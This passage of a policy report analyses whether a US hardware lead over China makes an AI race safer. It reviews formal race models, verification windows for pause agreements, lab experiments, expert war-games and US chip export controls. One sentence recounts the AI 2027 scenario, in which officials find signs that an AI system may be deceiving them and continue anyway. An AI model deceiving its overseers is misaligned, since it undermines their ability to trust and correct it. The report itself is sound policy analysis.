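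The leader is so cooperative because pausing barely changes its chance of a safe victory. With a gap of 0.3, it would win 95 percent of the time by racing, but 15 percent of those wins would end in disaster, leaving an 81 percent chance of a safe victory. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 82 percent of the time, always safely. But in this game someone wins even when both sides pause, usually the leader. A real moratorium would require the leader to give up the prize, at least for a while, which it would like much less.

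Less hostility also lowers the cost at which the laggard joins a pause. That cost falls from 3.93 to 2.45 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, so that the loser still gets something. More uncertainty about who will win lowers it too, because skipping safety then brings less benefit. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the cost to 1.88.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, while real states could react to each other over years. The states in the model also agree on how bad a disaster would be (C). If American officials put C at 5 and Chinese officials put it at 2, then at a gap of 0.3 the United States pauses and China races, though the American estimate alone would suggest that both should stop.

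Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, directly disputes the idea that a terrible enough disaster will restrain both sides. Tan's model is a winner-takes-all race between equals that is already under way. Each side expects its rival to deploy if it does not, so it faces the catastrophe either way. The severity of the catastrophe therefore drops out of the decision, and increasing it deters nobody. A worse catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which both sides deploy at an expected loss. Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result because, in their game, a state that pauses makes the outcome safer whenever it wins. The two models differ on whether one side's restraint lowers the danger. A large lead is one of the few things that could make restraint effective, since a careful leader would probably still finish first.

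### Whether catching up still pays

Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races*, a 1999 article in the journal International Organization, models a race in which a state tries harder the further it falls behind. This is a more worrying result for a country with a wide lead.

Whether a distant laggard tries harder or gives up depends largely on the value of coming second. A company that comes second in a patent race may get nothing, so if it is far behind it does better to save its money, but a state that acquires a weapon second still closes a dangerous gap. Suppose the harm to a state is 4 if it is one year behind, 12 if it is two years behind and 24 if it is three years behind, because a rival with a longer lead can do more damage. A crash programme that gains one year costs 8 in the same units. A state three years behind would start the programme because it would avoid 12 in harm, while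 a state one year behind would not, because it would avoid only 4.

AI chips are more like weapons than patents, because China's hospitals, factories and armed forces could use better chips and models even if an American lab had reached every milestone first. A wide hardware gap therefore seems unlikely to make Beijing give up. But Koubi's result is about effort, and a state can spend more on research without testing less. Stafford and colleagues hold the speed of research fixed to study caution. Together, the two models suggest a worrying sequence. Denying chips to a laggard sets it back until rushing is pointless, the laggard works harder, and some years later it is close enough for rushing to be worth the risk.

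### Whether the race has a finish line

A laggard takes safety risks because the race is about to end. If being first brings only a temporary advantage, the laggard doesn't face a last chance to catch up, and the leader can slow down without losing everything. A Lawfare essay argues that an AI race has no finish line short of conquest, and that knowledge leaks to those behind. People who expect AI to start improving itself disagree because they think a small lead at the right moment could become permanent.

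*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without an end. Each of two firms earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls, and disaster becomes possible when the best system gets ahead of that knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

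Whether the two firms race or show restraint depends on the effective disaster rate. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain restraint. Above 1, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, either restraint or a permanent race is possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

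In the restrained equilibrium, the firm that is behind always races. The leader may pause until either safety or its rival catches up, and once the two firms are level they advance together only as fast as safety does. The laggard's racing does no harm, because only the most advanced system is dangerous. The leader gives up its lead to give safety time to catch up, which is roughly what the optimists hope Washington will do. But if safety is too far behind, waiting for it is not worthwhile and the leader keeps racing. In the model, the leader also has to let its rival draw level, which chip controls are meant to prevent. Fudenberg and Koh do not give the leader any way to slow its rival down. A leader that had one could probably pause for longer, but the two firms might never draw level and so never begin to hold back together.

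### Rivals inside the leading country

All of these results describe two players, and treating the United States as one player ignores competition among American labs. With more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formula uses only the gap between the best and the second best. If both are American, their lead over China does not affect the winner's safety. If precautions take twelve months, a lab one month ahead of an American competitor has a gap of 0.08. Even at a mild enmity of 0.3, its safety level would be only 0.28.

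*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of competition among three labs as they move from AI that can automate the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first lab to arrive has the best chance of a commercial prize, but all three can lose everything in a shared catastrophe. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the transition takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule designed for their joint benefit.

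Gan assumes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe in the race and finds a risk of about 4 percent under the rule. Gan attributes about 65 percent of that difference to the contest for first place, and the rest to each lab's neglect of the danger its speed creates for the others. If the assumed risk is 25 percent, the contest's share falls to 44 percent. Making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers the risk only to 54 percent if they keep racing. A lab that slows down on its own lowers the risk much less than the common rule does, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

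A lead over China makes it less risky for Washington to impose a common rule on American labs, because they could slow down together for some months without a Chinese lab overtaking them. The lead does nothing to end the contest among those labs, so how much it calms racing depends on whether the government imposes such a rule.

The supply of chips can affect how cautious labs are, separately from how fast they move. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can make its arrival more or less dangerous, depending on the size of the market. By the same logic, taking chips away from a lab delays it but may make the system it eventually builds safer or less safe.

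### When denial raises enmity

The most important omission in these models is that none distinguishes a lead gained through better products from one gained by denying rivals hardware. The size of the lead and the degree of enmity are separate parameters, so a modeller can change one without changing the other, but a government that tightens export controls may change both at once.

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that enmity might be high because the states are already rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing would do a great deal of harm. Denying a rival AI hardware could plausibly add to both, by giving it a grievance and by showing it how Washington uses an advantage.

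In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the winner's safety is the gap divided by enmity, so a wider gap increases safety only if it grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. Suppose tighter controls double the compute gap from sevenfold to fourteenfold, in line with Rhodium Group's estimate, and each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability. The lead then grows from 2.8 doublings to 3.8, or by about 36 percent. If enmity rises by 40 percent in response, from 0.5 to 0.7, the leader ends up slightly less careful than before.

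Having fewer chips makes the laggard less likely to win by rushing, which discourages gambling, but greater enmity encourages it by making losing worse. In the simplified example above, if denial leaves the laggard's chance of winning unchanged, the laggard waits at an enmity of 0.2 and gambles at 0.3. If denial instead cuts that chance from 39 percent to 4 percent, the laggard waits at both levels.

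Supporters of tight controls can reply that enmity is already close to its maximum. If Chinese leaders think an American victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, whether because of Taiwan or something else, the controls cannot make them much more hostile and mainly widen the American lead. But if they would now accept second place fairly calmly, the controls could greatly reduce safety on both sides.

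## Models of whether a lead makes agreement easier

The models in the last section don't include treaties or inspectors, though many people in AI want both. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

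Some Americans think a wide lead would make agreement easier. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, proposes extending the lead over China partly to "increase US leverage in international negotiations". Formal models support a narrower claim, which is more about time than leverage.

### Why an agreement needs time to respond

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop improving their best models, and China secretly starts again. The response window is the time in which an American reply can still work. In that time, American officials have to discover the cheating, decide what to do and restart their own programme. If Chinese models pull ahead first, the reply comes too late, and a Chinese government that expects this has a good reason to cheat.

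Its length depends mainly on how fast the cheat can catch up. A laggard improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas and methods from the leader. Once the leader stops, the laggard has less and less left to copy. For a laggard whose own research moves at a constant speed, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the laggard's own research when the leader stops.

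Suppose a laggard is 6 units behind and at first gains 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. At that rate it would catch up in six months, but it needs twelve because less diffuses as the gap narrows. Its progress slows to 0.6 units a month when the gap has halved and to little more than 0.2 near the end. If the gap is 12 units instead, catching up takes 16.5 months. Halving the laggard's own research, as a chip shortage might, has the same effect as doubling the gap. A wide lead in models or hardware therefore lengthens the response window, but doubling the lead does not double the window.

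### An agreement with a clock

Gan built the model to test a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China pause the development of their most advanced AI in 2035 and restart in 2040. In the main example, the pause is 36 months long. The laggard is six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Whether an agreement can hold then depends on five steps:

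1. Both countries gain from restraint. Each values a pause that both respect at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0.
2. Each is also tempted to cheat. A secret advance is worth 3.2 if the other side doesn't find it in time. If the other side does, it restarts, and both are back in the race at 1.0.
3. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5.
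4. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. At the price Gan assumes, that pays for inspections that would take 18 months, on average, to uncover a secret programme.
5. Such inspections have a 32 percent chance of finding it within 6.89 months. If the window is shorter than that, the two countries will not pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

Even if everyone complies with the pause, the laggard's catch-up time shrinks, because both countries keep installing chips (compute doubles every six months in the example) and a secret programme that starts later has more compute. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although the gap between the two countries' models stays the same. Plan A's pause would last sixty months, but the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then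 on the agreement cannot hold.

Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement hold through month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement can hold only through month 10.9. If the laggard makes a verified commitment to match the leader's safety research, the agreement can hold through month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

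Even before month 18.9, the agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat will still race. Under the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance also has a 68 percent chance of success. A nervous defence ministry might not accept that risk, even if the expected values favour the agreement.

### Two opposite effects of a lead

Gan then models a stronger laggard, which is still six months behind but does more of its own research and copies less. In a separate test, Gan changes how much control each country expects to win if the agreement collapses into a contested race.

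| Change to the main example | Laggard's catch-up time at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last month the agreement can hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (laggard's own research equals 2 percent of the leader's compute) | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Own research equals 7 percent of the leader's compute | 9.1 | 6.89 | 8.0 |
| Own research equals 18 percent | 7.6 | 6.89 | 2.5 |
| Equal compute, no copying | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never starts |
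| Leader would take 55 percent of control | 12.0 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| Leader would take 60 percent of control | 12.0 | 11.15 | 2.9 |

China is probably closer to the stronger laggards than to the one in the main example. Wang estimates a sevenfold gap, which would give China about 14 percent of American compute. If both countries put the same share of their chips into research and use them equally well, an agreement on Gan's other inputs would last until roughly month 4. If strict controls doubled the gap, as Rhodium Group thinks they could, the agreement would last until about month 8.

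A lead in hardware can also make up for a small lead in models. If the laggard copies nothing, an agreement can start only if the laggard is at least 11.6 months behind with as much compute as the leader, 7.3 months behind with half as much, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter. Agreement is hardest between two countries with equally good models, since whichever cheats is ahead at once. It works only if gaining a decisive lead would take a long secret advance, at least 6.89 months in the example.

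A lead only makes agreement easier in the results so far, but it makes agreement harder in the results on control. In the main example, each country would win half of the control in a contested race, and the agreement preserves those shares. If the leader would win 55 percent, the laggard gets less from both complying and racing, but a successful secret advance is worth as much to it as before. The chance of getting caught then has to be 38 percent to deter it, or 43 percent if the leader would win 60 percent. The laggard is also willing to pay less for monitoring. Both changes raise the window that the agreement needs.

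A wide hardware lead would presumably both lengthen the window and increase the leader's share of control. Gan's model does not link the two effects, so it cannot give the net result. To keep an agreement viable until month 18.9 when the leader would take 60 percent of control, the lead would have to lengthen the window on that date by more than four months. Another option would be to promise the laggard a larger share under the agreement than it could win by racing.

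The dates deserve little weight. Gan takes some inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, including an 18-month race to AI that outperforms top human experts and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. That forecasting group, which also wrote Plan A, offered the figures "for the sake of example". Gan chose numbers for how much the two countries value survival and control, with no evidence to guide the choice.

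Other assumptions could affect more than the date. The example treats a country as beaten once its rival's models overtake its own. But a leader that stayed paused for all 36 months while the laggard cheated would still reach expert-level AI first after restarting, so the cheating would not be decisive if only reaching that level first matters. The national payoffs also assume less danger than the AI Futures Project's scenario does. If a race carries that scenario's risk of about 80 percent, a leader that catches the laggard cheating would rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

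### Slowing the chips or slowing the copying

Gan also compares ways to lengthen the window. Cutting the laggard's own research speed by 25 percent, a stand-in for hardware restrictions, raises its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate of diffusion, a stand-in for better protection of algorithms, raises it to 14.9 months. If the leader pauses alone for as long as it can without losing its lead, the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent with neither measure, 24 percent with the hardware cut and 18 percent with slower diffusion.

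That does not make secrecy the better policy, because the cuts being compared differ in size. A 10 percent cut to either one adds about 0.6 months. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so slowing the laggard by 25 percent requires cutting its research compute by 44 percent. Gan does not address the cost or feasibility of either measure.

The model also assumes that the laggard does not respond to denial by spending more, building its own chips or moving chips from customers to research, although Koubi's race model suggests that a state may try harder the further it falls behind. If the laggard restored its research compute, the 1.5 months would disappear. A bigger worry is that denial might turn a country that mostly copies into one that can advance without the leader. Unlike independent research, copying yields less as the gap closes. In Gan's example, a laggard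 that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in 6 months instead of 12.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Both countries stop in Gan's agreement, whereas Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a bargain in which only the laggard stops. They named the bargain after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants and helps countries run them safely.

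In this model, two states make AI discoveries one at a time. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings ordinary benefits, and one will produce a transformative AI that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. The states can strike a bargain in which the laggard gives up research and the leader hands over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

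The leader is then certain to finish first. The laggard gets free technology that the leader has already tested, and there are fewer accidents because only one country is experimenting. Sharing in this model includes not imposing an export control, so a hardware leader that let its rival buy last year's chips would be doing something close to sharing.

A wider gap makes the laggard more willing to accept a deal but can make the leader less willing to offer one. When ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops researching without a deal. When they are worth more, it stops only under a deal, which the leader must also want. In one example with high stakes, a laggard that is one discovery behind prefers to race, and a leader that is three or more ahead prefers not to share, so they reach a deal only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks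 effect.

Higher stakes can make a bargain easier. In the same example, if the harm of losing the race falls from 4 to 1, the two sides don't agree at any gap, because the leader is no longer worried enough to share anything. If the laggard's accidents would harm the leader enough, the leader will also share, however far ahead it is. AI's ordinary benefits are already large, so an agreement with China probably depends on how much Washington fears losing the race or being harmed by a Chinese accident.

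The leader could offer money instead of sharing technology, but then the gap would grow. At some point the laggard would be too far behind to resume the race, and the leader could stop paying. A laggard that expects this would break the deal shortly before that point, and a leader that expects the laggard to do so would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal can fail before the first one is made. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat. The widest possible lead is therefore hard to combine with a treaty, since the laggard has less reason to believe the leader's promises once it can no longer punish the leader for breaking them.

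Stafford and Trager also tested the bargain under secrecy. It can hold if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, for instance when accidents are costly or transformative AI is a long way off. It can also hold if the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, as long as the leader hands over technology on a fixed schedule. But a leader whose research has repeatedly failed may have nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

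### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain

Their historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries without it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. A 1958 American intelligence estimate had listed several of the objectors as capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers revised the draft, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised the other members access to civilian nuclear technology and "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses.

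Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The objectors were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to prefer help with reactors over building one. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have them.

Other scholars doubt that the treaty was a trade of this kind. Dane Swango argues that Washington had not committed to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Several statistical studies suggest that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. India's nuclear test in 1974 led most suppliers to make treaty membership a condition of help, and Rebecca Davis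 Gibbons found that the prospect of help then persuaded some countries to join. Her finding helps explain how the treaty gained members, but it is weaker evidence of why the superpowers wrote it.

The treaty is also a weak guide to a bargain with China over AI. Many of its members relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and China has no such ally in AI. India, Pakistan and Israel, which had strong motives and the ability to build a bomb, never joined. China tested a bomb in 1964, so it qualified as a nuclear power under the treaty and had to give up much less than states without one, but it still didn't join until 1992. Inspectors can also tell power station fuel from bomb material much more easily than a harmless training run from a dangerous one.

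### Progress that the other side cannot see

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a broken promise months late. Fudenberg and Koh added such a delay to their model of an endless race, in which two evenly matched firms can agree to advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed and AI models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

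The arrangement can survive longer delays when the danger is greater. With the figures from the earlier example, it survives any delay if the effective disaster rate is above 1, and delays up to a maximum length if the rate is between 0.5 and 1. Raising a constant disaster rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes that maximum about seven times as long, at the discount rate Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustrations. They suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress.

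The firms start even in that version, so it does not test the effect of an existing lead. But it suggests that a leader would have trouble getting credit for restraint. If American labs paused but kept stronger models to themselves, Chinese officials would struggle to tell the pause from a slow release schedule.

Better monitoring does not always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If detection is very slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if the other did. Faster detection makes an endless race harder to sustain, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the firms trust each other only moderately, initial improvements in monitoring can eliminate the outcome in which both stop early,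 and only much faster detection restores it. In Gan's model, countries agree on a common starting date, which removes most of the incentive to wait, so an agreement between governments should probably set one.

### When a leader still needs a bargain

A lead helps agreement most when inspections are slow or expensive, because the leader then needs the extra time to detect cheating. The lead must be in something the laggard cannot quickly acquire alone, so a lead in hardware helps more than a lead in ideas. The laggard must also get enough from the agreement, in technology or a share of AI's benefits, to prefer it to secretly trying to gain everything.

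The leader must also fear something to want a treaty. If it is almost sure to win and thinks the laggard's systems are too weak to cause a disaster, a treaty offers it little and requires it to share technology and admit inspectors. It may hold back anyway, like the leader with a wide gap in the game by Roussel and colleagues. But if the laggard gets that restraint without giving anything up, it has less reason to hold back in return.

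Denying chips to the laggard therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce but may make both sides less interested in signing one. A leader that wanted an agreement could offer to relax its controls in steps, allowing sales of older chips as better ones came out. The laggard would then gain from complying while the gap stayed roughly constant. The leader would have to make this offer while it still feared the race enough to keep its side of the deal.

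## Experiments and simulation games

The models in the last two sections assume that each side works out its best move. People don't always do this, so some researchers have paid volunteers to race each other in simple games, and others have asked officials and experts to play governments in an AI crisis.

### A race between paid volunteers

The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released in July 2026. Its main finding, that players who were behind took more risks, is less certain than the title suggests.

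Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs, with each player running a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either a Safe move of 1 step or an Unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Unsafe moves also earned slightly more points during the race.

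The winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if every move was Unsafe.

Even at the highest risk level, a player could gain a lot by taking a small risk. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always move Safe tie and get 50 points each. If one of them moves Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and has only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so its expected prize rises from 50 to 90 points.

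Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. Players moved Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and 64 percent of the time in a group the researchers added later, where the maximum risk was 10 percent.

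The result about falling behind is exploratory, because the researchers looked for it after these predictions had failed. Exploratory results are more likely to be flukes, since anyone who checks many patterns will find some by chance. The analysis used 2,888 decisions by 338 players to estimate how the odds of an Unsafe move depended on a player's lead and on both players' last moves. When both had just moved Safe, the coefficient on the lead was −0.296, so being one step further ahead would lower a 50 percent chance of an Unsafe move to 43 percent. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In a version that ignored what each player did in the first round, the coefficient was −0.238 and was not significant (p = 0.113).

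The opponent's last move had a stronger effect. An Unsafe move by the opponent would raise a player's chance of moving Unsafe from 50 percent to 65 percent (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). Falling two steps further behind would have about the same effect, but that takes at least four rounds.

A lead also stopped restraining players once they had moved Unsafe themselves. The coefficients from the first version imply these changes in the odds of an Unsafe move for each extra step of lead:

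| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds per step of lead |
| --- | --- |
| Both Safe | Down 26 percent |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | Down 8 percent |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | Up 19 percent |
| Both Unsafe | Up 23 percent |

The rules of the game may explain part of this. Everyone started level, and moving Unsafe was the only way to get ahead, so the player in front had always moved Unsafe more often. The higher average rate of Unsafe moves among winners therefore doesn't show that winning made them reckless. The effect of a lead is hard to isolate because habitual risk-takers tend to get ahead and then keep taking risks. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of the lead for all players, regardless of their previous move, the coefficient was slightly positive and not significant.

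They also ran the kind of regression they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In it, the coefficient on the lead was −0.286 (p = 0.064) and the coefficient on the opponent's last move fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Both have the same sign as before but narrowly miss significance. I trust the direction of the copying effect more than its size.

A lead in this game is a poor proxy for a lead in chips, because these players got ahead by taking risks, whereas American labs lead in compute by having more and better hardware. A closer test would give one player a longer step at random. To test hardware denial, the game could let that player pay to shorten the opponent's step. The game would also be more realistic if a setback hurt both players, as an AI disaster would.

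### Trailing players in other contests

Economists ran laboratory contests like this long before anyone applied them to AI. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary of that work, people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize, though the effect depends on the details of the contest.

Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka's *Risk-taking tournaments* (2010) describes an experiment in which two players, one of whom could have a head start, chose between a safe and a risky strategy. The paper's theory predicted that the choice would depend on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. Most participants behaved roughly as predicted.

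Whether the leader should gamble when the laggard does depends on whether their gambles succeed together. Suppose the leader is 2 points ahead, and a gamble adds 3 points a quarter of the time, subtracts 3 a quarter of the time and otherwise changes nothing. If only the laggard gambles, it wins 25 percent of the time. If both gamble and the outcomes are independent, the laggard wins 31 percent of the time, so the leader should play safe. But if the same draw decides both gambles, the leader always wins by gambling too, because it keeps its 2-point lead.

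AI labs may often be in the second situation. Two labs that train similar models and skip the same test will probably either both avoid harm or both run into the same problem, so a leader that sees a laggard skip the test can protect its lead by skipping it too. A wide lead makes this less necessary, since the laggard's gamble is less likely to win the race.

Evidence from professional weightlifting suggests that people take the most risk when they are close behind. Lifters have to announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, so an observer can see how much risk they choose to take. Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) found that lifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, while those in front or far back took less. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts this pattern for a laggard with a realistic chance of winning. The result is more convincing than one from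 a game for £2 because these were professionals competing for large rewards. But weightlifting differs from an AI race in that a failed lift hurts mainly the lifter and second place still wins a medal.

Patent-race experiments measure effort rather than risk. Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) tested a theory by Christopher Harris and John Vickers in which two firms pay for progress and luck affects how fast it comes. The theory predicts that firms invest most when they are level and that the leader invests more than the follower. Zizzo found only partial support for it. In a later experiment by Zizzo, Yves Breitmoser and Jonathan Tan (2010), the race had no fixed end and firms could win several prizes. Firms invested most when they were close, and in most versions one side ended up with a lasting lead.

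The later result supports the view that a wide gap calms a race, and counts against Koubi's prediction that a state tries harder the further it falls behind. But a student who stops investing in a patent race keeps the money, whereas China would have a reason to keep investing in chips because even second place would be valuable. These experiments are therefore a better guide to companies, which can move to another product, than to governments.

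### Experts playing governments

Simulation games put the choices in a more realistic setting. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI, typically with four teams playing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that companies usually ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. They also found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI.

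Those attacks fit Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument about sabotage, but not their hope that the threat alone would keep the peace. The developers drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years, but those games were not a controlled comparison, with half played under a wide hardware gap and half under a narrow one. The companies' behaviour also supports the point, made in the section on formal models, that a country's lead over its foreign rival does little to stop its own companies racing each other.

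RAND, an American research organisation that advises the government, runs a larger series of exercises. RAND says players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Girven counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part. The runs added up to more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per run.

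*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario close to the question of how a leader reacts to a laggard's crash programme. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked for direct government support. The published summary does not mention a compute gap.

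Many players wanted to speed up American labs. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about the larger aim. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American progress or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

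All these players faced the same scenario, so the size of the lead cannot explain why they disagreed. Predd and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to what players believed about AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players were also unsure whether to believe the Chinese timetable or the American company's claim, and wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. A hardware lead gives officials more time to check, but that time is of little use if they bypass the procedures for checking.

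The organisers wrote China's crash programme into the scenario, so the exercise cannot show whether export controls would provoke one. It shows only how Americans might respond, and some wanted to go faster.

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario that the AI Futures Project wrote after drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. In it, China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, but steals the leading American model and is soon about two months behind. In one of the two endings, the Americans find signs that their newest system may be deceiving them but carry on because China is so close. The scenario is fiction, and the AI Futures Project chose the ending, but it is a plausible account of how a government with a very large lead in chips could feel that it had no time for precautions.

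The most relevant exercise may be one whose details and results are classified. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* reports that in 2022 Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had several government agencies plan for an AI arms race with China, including trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. The US introduced its main chip controls in October of that year, so officials may have considered China's likely reaction beforehand, but outsiders cannot tell what they expected.

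### Volunteers, role players and real officials

Joshua Kertzer (2022) examined experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups usually responded to the same experimental change in much the same way. So if volunteers copy an opponent's risky move, officials may well be inclined to do the same. But Kertzer compared people answering questions individually, so his findings are weaker evidence about governments, where staff prepare options, agencies argue and a decision can take months.

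After each round, the volunteers also saw exactly how far ahead or behind they were and whether the other player had moved Safe or Unsafe. By contrast, American officials have only a rough idea of how much compute China has, and neither government can easily see how carefully the other's labs test their models before release. A lab might therefore become careless because it wrongly believes a rival is, or fail to copy a rival's precautions because it never heard about them.

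Role players know more about policy, but nothing bad happens to them if they start a war. A two-hour simulated crisis also encourages dramatic moves, because players who choose to wait six months for better information have little to do. And when people outside China play its government, they act out their own theory of how Beijing behaves. If they already believe that a state denied chips will attack or launch a crash programme, the game will seem to confirm it. I would therefore use these games to find possibilities that planners have missed, and would not treat the share of games that end in an attack as the probability of a real attack.

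This evidence is mainly about precautions. It modestly supports the prediction that a laggard within reach of the leader will take more risks, and the weightlifters are probably the best evidence. It gives less support to the idea that a lead by itself makes the leader careful, since being ahead restrained the volunteers only when they had just moved Safe. If the copying effect holds up, the leader's behavior may matter more than the size of its lead. An American lab might do more to encourage Chinese precautions by testing a model thoroughly, and letting Chinese labs see that it has done so, than by extending its lead a few months.

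## How large the hardware lead is and how firmly the bloc holds

According to the theories, models and experiments, the effect of dominance depends on how wide the gap is and whether there is one leader or several. The size of the American lead and the unity of the US-led bloc therefore matter, but both are hard to measure, partly because Washington keeps changing its rules.

### American chip controls since 2022

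The first broad controls, introduced on 7 October 2022, restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits. A second package in October 2023 closed such loopholes and covered more products and countries, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Sellers also began to need a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, even if those companies took delivery elsewhere. In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines to the controls.

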